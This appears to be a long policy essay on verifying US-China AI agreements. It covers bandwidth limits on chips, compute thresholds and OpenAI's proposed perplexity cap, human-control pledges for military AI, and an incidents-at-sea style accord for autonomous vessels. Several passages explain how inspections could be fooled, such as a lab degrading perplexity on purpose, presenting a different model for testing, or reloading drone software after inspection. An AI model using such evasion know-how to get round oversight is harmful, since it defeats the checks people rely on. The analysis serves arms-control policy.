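One of Scher and Thiergart's favoured methods may escape this difficulty. Inspectors would limit how fast data can flow in and out of small groups of chips, for example 128 at a time. The chips could still serve customers, because sending text answers takes little bandwidth. Training a large model across many groups takes far more, so it would become impractically slow. The inspectors would have to guard the cables but would never see the code. Scher and Thiergart think the method needs only minor changes to existing equipment. It would suit data centres that serve finished models better than those where researchers run many kinds of work.

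Estimates for hardware differ widely. Harack and colleagues think that engineers could design, build and deploy separate monitoring devices after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside chips would take several years. Baker and colleagues say the same kinds of device still have many unsolved problems. The two groups differ partly because they are timing different things. A team can build a network tap in months, but it takes longer to prove that a determined government can't fool it and to install it across an industry.

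All these figures are informed guesses by people who want verification to succeed, and no government has tested the methods at full scale. An agreement signed in 2027 would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras, interviews and spies. The two countries could shorten the wait if each fitted the devices to one ordinary data centre and invited the other's engineers to attack them, much as American and Soviet scientists tried out their instruments in 1988. They could do this before agreeing on any limits.

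### What a rule should limit

Even perfect inspections are useless if the rule being checked doesn't cover the danger. Many proposals limit the compute used in training because it is easier to measure than what a model can do, but the limits differ widely. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared cap training runs, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold range.

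Recent figures from Anthropic make the higher ceilings look ineffective. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A ban on runs above that level would have allowed most of these models. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in ability.

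#### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Kaplan was replying to a proposal that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made on 30 November. They proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a lab could pass one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

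OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to each of the N words or word fragments that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. If the probability were one in four, its perplexity would be 4. Lower scores are better, so the agreement would limit models by setting a minimum perplexity.

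A rule based on perplexity, unlike one based on counting operations, accounts for improvements in algorithms. If a lab finds an algorithm that gets six times as much from the same chips, perplexity falls even though training compute stays the same. The test is also quick to run, and a trusted cluster could run it on secret text.

Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also objected that it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab that had reached the perplexity limit could still use it to make its models more capable.

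The objection about gaming is especially serious for an agreement between rivals. A perplexity limit would reverse labs' usual incentive to score well, and it is easy to make a model predict text badly. Inspectors would have to know that the model they tested was the one in use, and that no better one existed elsewhere. Baker and colleagues set out to verify these same claims. A perplexity limit would therefore change the final measurement but leave inspectors with most of the work that comes before it.

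#### Other things to limit

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Labs use it for the final training run and for the many experiments that lead to better algorithms. A rule could therefore limit a lab's total compute, or the number of new chips. Baker and colleagues mention rules on chip production and on expensive experiments as a costly way to slow efficiency gains. Such rules would address the weakness in the table above, but they would also restrict much harmless work, and the leading country might see less reason to accept them than the one behind.

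A rule about procedure would need less verification than a ban on training certain models. The two countries could require every developer to test a frontier model for agreed dangers before releasing it widely, and to fix any problems the tests found. Inspectors would still need to know which models existed. But a government that secretly skipped the tests would usually gain only a few weeks or months on its rival, far less than one that secretly trained a forbidden model. Because a government would have less to gain from cheating, checks that catch only some violations could be enough to deter it.

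## Rules for military AI

Most of the rules that governments have discussed for military AI are about procedure, such as who must approve an attack or how an uncrewed boat should behave near a rival's ship. They leave each country free to build the weapons it wants. The United States and China have reportedly agreed on two such rules, one for nuclear weapons in November 2024 and a broader one in November 2026.

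### The two statements on human control

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before.

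Beijing published the nuclear sentence in nearly the same words. China's formal readout, reproduced in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, omits the sentence on military AI, but it appears in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued the next day. Both governments therefore accepted both sentences, although Beijing gave the one on military AI less prominence.

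The nuclear statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, which a leader makes based on information from other people and machines. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly signaled incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so a government could give his job to an AI system and still comply with the Lima wording. According to Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, American policy at the time of the Lima statement went further by keeping a human "in the loop" for informing nuclear decisions as well as executing them.

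The second statement is known mainly from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who described it the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne quotes three versions from the same interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI)
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
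- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first rule would cover a drone's choice of a single target, while the third might cover only the order that starts a campaign.

China's account of the meeting is even vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but its account does not mention military decisions. This is compatible with what Bessent said, but it commits the Chinese armed forces to much less. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the military pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and neither had published an agreed text by early December.

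"Involved" could mean that a person chooses each target, that a person watches the system and can stop it, or only that someone switched it on. The difference matters most in defence. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 20 kilometres in about 67 seconds, which is too little time for a person to assess each target if dozens arrive together. Navies already have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. A strict reading of Bessent's first version would forbid this, and it seems unlikely that either navy would accept that.

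### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

Vague rules can still be useful if the officers who apply them meet regularly to discuss particular cases. The American and Soviet navies began doing this in 1972.

During the 1960s, US and Soviet ships bumped each other and their aircraft made threatening passes. According to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs needed only two sessions of nine days each because they treated the subject as practical and kept politics out of it, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The US Navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

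Its main rules were simple:

- Ships take steps to avoid collisions and keep out of the other side's formations.
- Ships that follow the other navy keep a safe distance and do not embarrass or endanger the ships they are watching.
- Captains use agreed flags, lights and sounds to show what they are about to do.
- Crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side, or shine searchlights at its bridges.
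- Pilots do not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.
- Each government gives three to five days' notice of activities at sea that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The agreement left captains to judge what distance was safe instead of setting one in metres, and it did not limit the number of ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review how captains had used that judgement.

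The annual reviews gave each navy a place to raise complaints. In 1980, after an incident involving the American landing ship *Harlan County*, US officials considered a response that needed the Pentagon's approval. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, objected that it could let the Soviets claim the United States had breached the agreement, and argued that the annual review was the proper place to seek redress. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) recounts that Cifrino prevailed and that an American delegation raised the case in Moscow two weeks later. Relations were so bad that year that the Americans refused to attend the social events, but they still went to the meeting. China, by contrast, suspended its maritime talks with the United States in 2022.

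### How much the agreement changed

The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) reports that incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, also said they were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Any count depends on what each navy chose to record, though, and most of the accessible evidence is American. Air University published a review of the naval historian David Winkler's book on these encounters that questions the American view that the other side was almost always at fault.

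The fall could also have other causes. Relations between the superpowers were improving in 1972, which might have made captains more careful even without an agreement. Technology can also reduce incidents. In a passage quoted by the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018), Winkler writes that mostly one-sided air duels killed more than a hundred American and Soviet aviators between 1945 and 1960. Incidents in the air fell sharply once American reconnaissance satellites were working, because satellites could collect much of the information that pilots had risked their lives to get.

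On the other hand, the Soviet navy kept growing through the 1970s, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* links the incidents of the 1960s partly to that build-up. More ships meant more chances to collide, so a fall in incidents during those years is more impressive than it would be if the navy had not grown.

The best evidence that the agreement worked comes from 1983, when relations between the two governments were too poor to explain Soviet restraint. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that September, Soviet ships harassed American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets that if the agreement meant anything, they should "cut it out", and "they did". This is one admiral's memory of one case, but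 the agreement probably caused a good part of the decline, though nobody can say how much.

The agreement did not end dangerous behaviour. In April 2016, while it was still in force, two Russian attack aircraft made low, close passes over the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic Sea. But other governments copied the idea. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed agreements of this kind with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

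*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues against a Chinese version of the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement. It points out that the Soviet navy operated around the world, that China has broken earlier promises in the South China Sea, and that international collision rules now cover most of what the navies needed in 1972. The last point is fair for crewed ships, especially since the American and Chinese militaries added their own non-binding rules in 2014, but it is less convincing for vessels without a captain to apply the rules.

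### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, the defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed addressing this problem with an agreement modelled on the 1972 one. Militaries would agree on how their autonomous ships, aircraft and other vehicles should behave when they meet.

A captain who sees an encounter going wrong can improvise, but software may keep following its instructions, and its developers have probably never tested it against a rival's software. Suppose one navy programs its boats to follow foreign vessels at 300 metres, and another programs its own to drive at any follower until it leaves. Each rule looks sensible to the people who wrote it, but together they could produce a long chase that neither government ordered.

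The 1972 wording would have to be translated for machines. A programmer can't use "embarrass" as an instruction, and even a safe distance has to become a number or a formula. The rules would work best where breaking them is against a country's own interest. For example, if two boats approach head-on and each is supposed to turn right, a boat that turns left endangers itself, so no inspector is needed to enforce the rule.

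Horowitz and Scharre suggested several other measures, including marking autonomous vehicles with lights, colours or radio signals so that a foreign crew knows it is dealing with a machine. Marking is inexpensive, but a navy may not want to reveal which of its boats have nobody on board to resist capture, and a dishonest navy could mark a crewed boat as uncrewed.

Militaries could also keep autonomous weapons out of certain areas, such as a disputed reef or a crowded strait. The simplest rule would ban all armed uncrewed vehicles there, because an observer could report a violation without knowing anything about the vehicle's software. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would be much harder to apply, since a boat that steers itself looks the same as one steered remotely.

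Advance notice of tests would work like the missile-launch notices that the United States and Russia exchange. A drone swarm taking off near a rival's coast is less alarming if the rival has known the date for a week. Shared testing standards would apply at an earlier stage. For example, two militaries could agree that every armed system must pass tests with its communications jammed, without having to show each other the results.

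Horowitz and Scharre wanted strict human control over nuclear launches and a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. The ban would fill a gap in the 2024 Lima statement. A leader could comply with the statement by personally ordering the launch of a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and then lose contact with the drone for days.

### When two uncrewed boats meet

Suppose an American survey boat and an armed Chinese patrol boat, both uncrewed, approach each other head-on in the South China Sea at 15 knots each. The gap between them closes at about 15 metres a second. Under an agreement of this kind, the encounter might go as follows:

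1. At five nautical miles, each boat's lights and radio signal identify it as uncrewed, name its owner and show whether an operator is in contact with it.
2. At two nautical miles, about four minutes before they would collide, each boat alerts its operator.
3. Both boats turn to starboard, as the ordinary collision rules require of powered vessels that meet head-on.
4. The Chinese boat loses contact with its operator. It signals this, slows down and keeps turning away, with its weapons locked.
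5. Both boats save their sensor records, and officers compare them at the next review meeting.

If the boats alerted their operators only at 500 metres, the operators would have 32 seconds to understand the situation and act.

The third step could be abused. If American boats always turn away, a Chinese boat can drive them out of an area by repeatedly heading straight for them. The agreement would therefore need to ban harassment, and the reviews would have to cover repeated incidents that were each harmless alone.

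The fourth step would probably be the hardest to negotiate. A boat that locks its weapons when it loses contact is easy to capture, because the other side only has to jam its radio. China seized an American underwater drone in 2016, so capture is a realistic concern. But a boat that is allowed to fire when jammed is the kind of autonomous weapon that the Shenzhen pledge seems meant to prevent. One compromise would let a jammed boat erase its data and flee but not shoot.

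The two governments would also have to agree on where the rules apply. The Cold War agreements covered waters outside anyone's territory, but China and the United States disagree about which parts of the South China Sea meet that description. The Air University review suggests looking at the settlement Washington and Moscow reached at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in September 1989. In a similar bargain for the South China Sea, China would make open acknowledgements and receive unspoken commitments in return.

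### Why compliance is hard to check

Foreign ships can see whether a boat shows its lights and turns in time to avoid a collision, but not whether a person approved a shot, because a gun looks the same from outside whether a human or a program fires it. An inspection would not settle the matter, since the owner could load different software afterwards. Data centres are easier to check in this respect because they stay in one place.

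*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, looks for checks that militaries might tolerate. No government will let foreigners read all the software in an armed drone, and inspectors might not understand it anyway. But a drone consists of many smaller systems, such as those for navigation, sensors, fuel and weapons, and inspectors need to see only the ones the rule covers.

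Mittelsteadt would divide the drone into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret. If the rule requires a human to approve each shot, the weapons system would go in a verification zone. Inspectors would assume that every secret part contains AI and check whether any of those parts can send the order to fire. A gateway program could let the navigation system pass target coordinates to the weapon but block any command to shoot that didn't come from the operator. Inspectors could read this program fairly easily because it would be short.

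This is a clever way to protect secrets, but militaries would have to design their drones around it. Existing systems are too interconnected to divide neatly, and the gateway might slow them down. Showing a rival how the weapons receive orders could also help the rival hack them.

#### Looking for AI chips

Inspectors could look for AI chips instead of examining software. If a weapons system has no AI chip and no connection to a part that has one, AI probably doesn't control it. An inspector can check this quickly without learning much about the system's design.

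Ordinary processors can also run AI programs, but more slowly, so the method works better for large, fast drones than for small ones. It has probably become weaker since 2021, because even phone processors now commonly include circuits for AI. Mittelsteadt recommends it only as a first check to decide which systems to inspect more closely.

#### Fingerprints of approved code

Inspectors can detect later changes by taking a digital fingerprint of the code they approved, like the ones rivals could use for private test questions. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the code, so inspectors can keep it without holding secrets. If the fingerprint they take at the next visit is different, the code has changed. A device on the drone could also send fingerprints at regular intervals.

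However, every security fix changes the fingerprint too, so inspectors would have to approve each update. They would also need to know that the device was reading the software actually in use, which is the problem British inspectors had with Huawei's equipment. And a fingerprint of the code may miss a change in settings. If an approved program has one mode that requires permission to fire and another that doesn't, an operator can switch between them without altering the code.

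Mittelsteadt also considers scrambling the code so that inspectors could store and compare a working copy without understanding it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, judged that an expert could take about a day to defeat the best scrambling methods available at the time.

#### Listening to the electronics

Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals as they work. A sensor attached to an approved drone could learn its normal pattern and alert inspectors when the pattern changes. The signals are usually too garbled to reveal the program itself, which helps protect the owner's secrets. In an experiment funded by DARPA, researchers using nearly the same method detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time.

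A military drone is harder to monitor than a laboratory device. Its signals change as the parts age, and power lines or radar jammers could disturb them. Even a low rate of false alarms would be a nuisance. Suppose that inspectors monitor 1,000 drones, that five have forbidden software, and that the sensor detects 99 percent of those five but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag about 15 drones, of which only about five had broken the rule. Inspecting 15 drones is still much easier than inspecting 1,000, but an alarm alone would not justify an accusation.

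All of these methods require a government to let inspectors reach its weapons and attach devices to them, and neither the United States nor China has offered anything like this.

### Who supports the international texts

The broader international rules don't provide for inspections either. In February 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which Horowitz worked on after joining the Pentagon. The declaration is not legally binding, but governments that endorse it promise to review new weapons for compliance with the law of war, train the people who use them, test systems throughout their working lives and make sure that someone can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

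Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but China, Russia and India had not. An early version called for human control over informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the United States dropped that passage before the first group of countries signed up in November 2023.

A series of summits on military AI has produced three further texts.

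| Summit text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Russia has endorsed none of these texts. Support fell as they became more specific, which is discouraging. About 60 countries accepted the first, a modest appeal, while only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the third. But the two governments that stayed out in February reportedly reached their own understanding in Shenzhen nine months later, so they may object less to human control than to negotiating it in a large group.

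### Whether a pledge that nobody can check is worth having

Sceptics can point to the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no system of inspections, and countries that believed the Soviet promise were worse off for it. Fearon's argument about signalling also supports the sceptics, because a government that intends to use autonomous weapons can promise human control just as easily as one that doesn't.

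Supporters reply that even a pledge that rivals don't believe influences a country's own armed forces. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase is vague, but such a rule gives a lawyer grounds to question a design and a procurement officer a reason to pay for a reliable link to the operator. Crews then train with that link. A government that later wanted to remove the human would have to change equipment and habits. That takes time, and foreign intelligence might notice. Mittelsteadt similarly argues that even imperfect checks can discourage cheating, because a government can't be sure it will escape notice.

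The value of a pledge depends largely on whether a government would want to break it. No president wants a machine to start a nuclear war without human approval, so the Lima statement is believable without inspections, but for the same reason it probably changed little. A military that is losing would have strong reasons to abandon human control of its drones, because jamming cuts the link to the operator and a drone that can choose its own targets keeps fighting when others stop. The broader pledge would therefore change more if governments kept it, but it is much harder to believe.

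A pledge can also do harm by changing how a rival interprets an accident. If a Chinese drone fired on an American ship today, officials in Washington might wonder whether its software had failed. But if they believed that China never let a drone fire without human approval, they would conclude that somebody had ordered the attack. A government that promises human control but doesn't maintain it therefore makes its own malfunctions more dangerous. To limit that risk, each side could state which defensive systems may fire automatically and use the planned AI incident channel to report malfunctions immediately.
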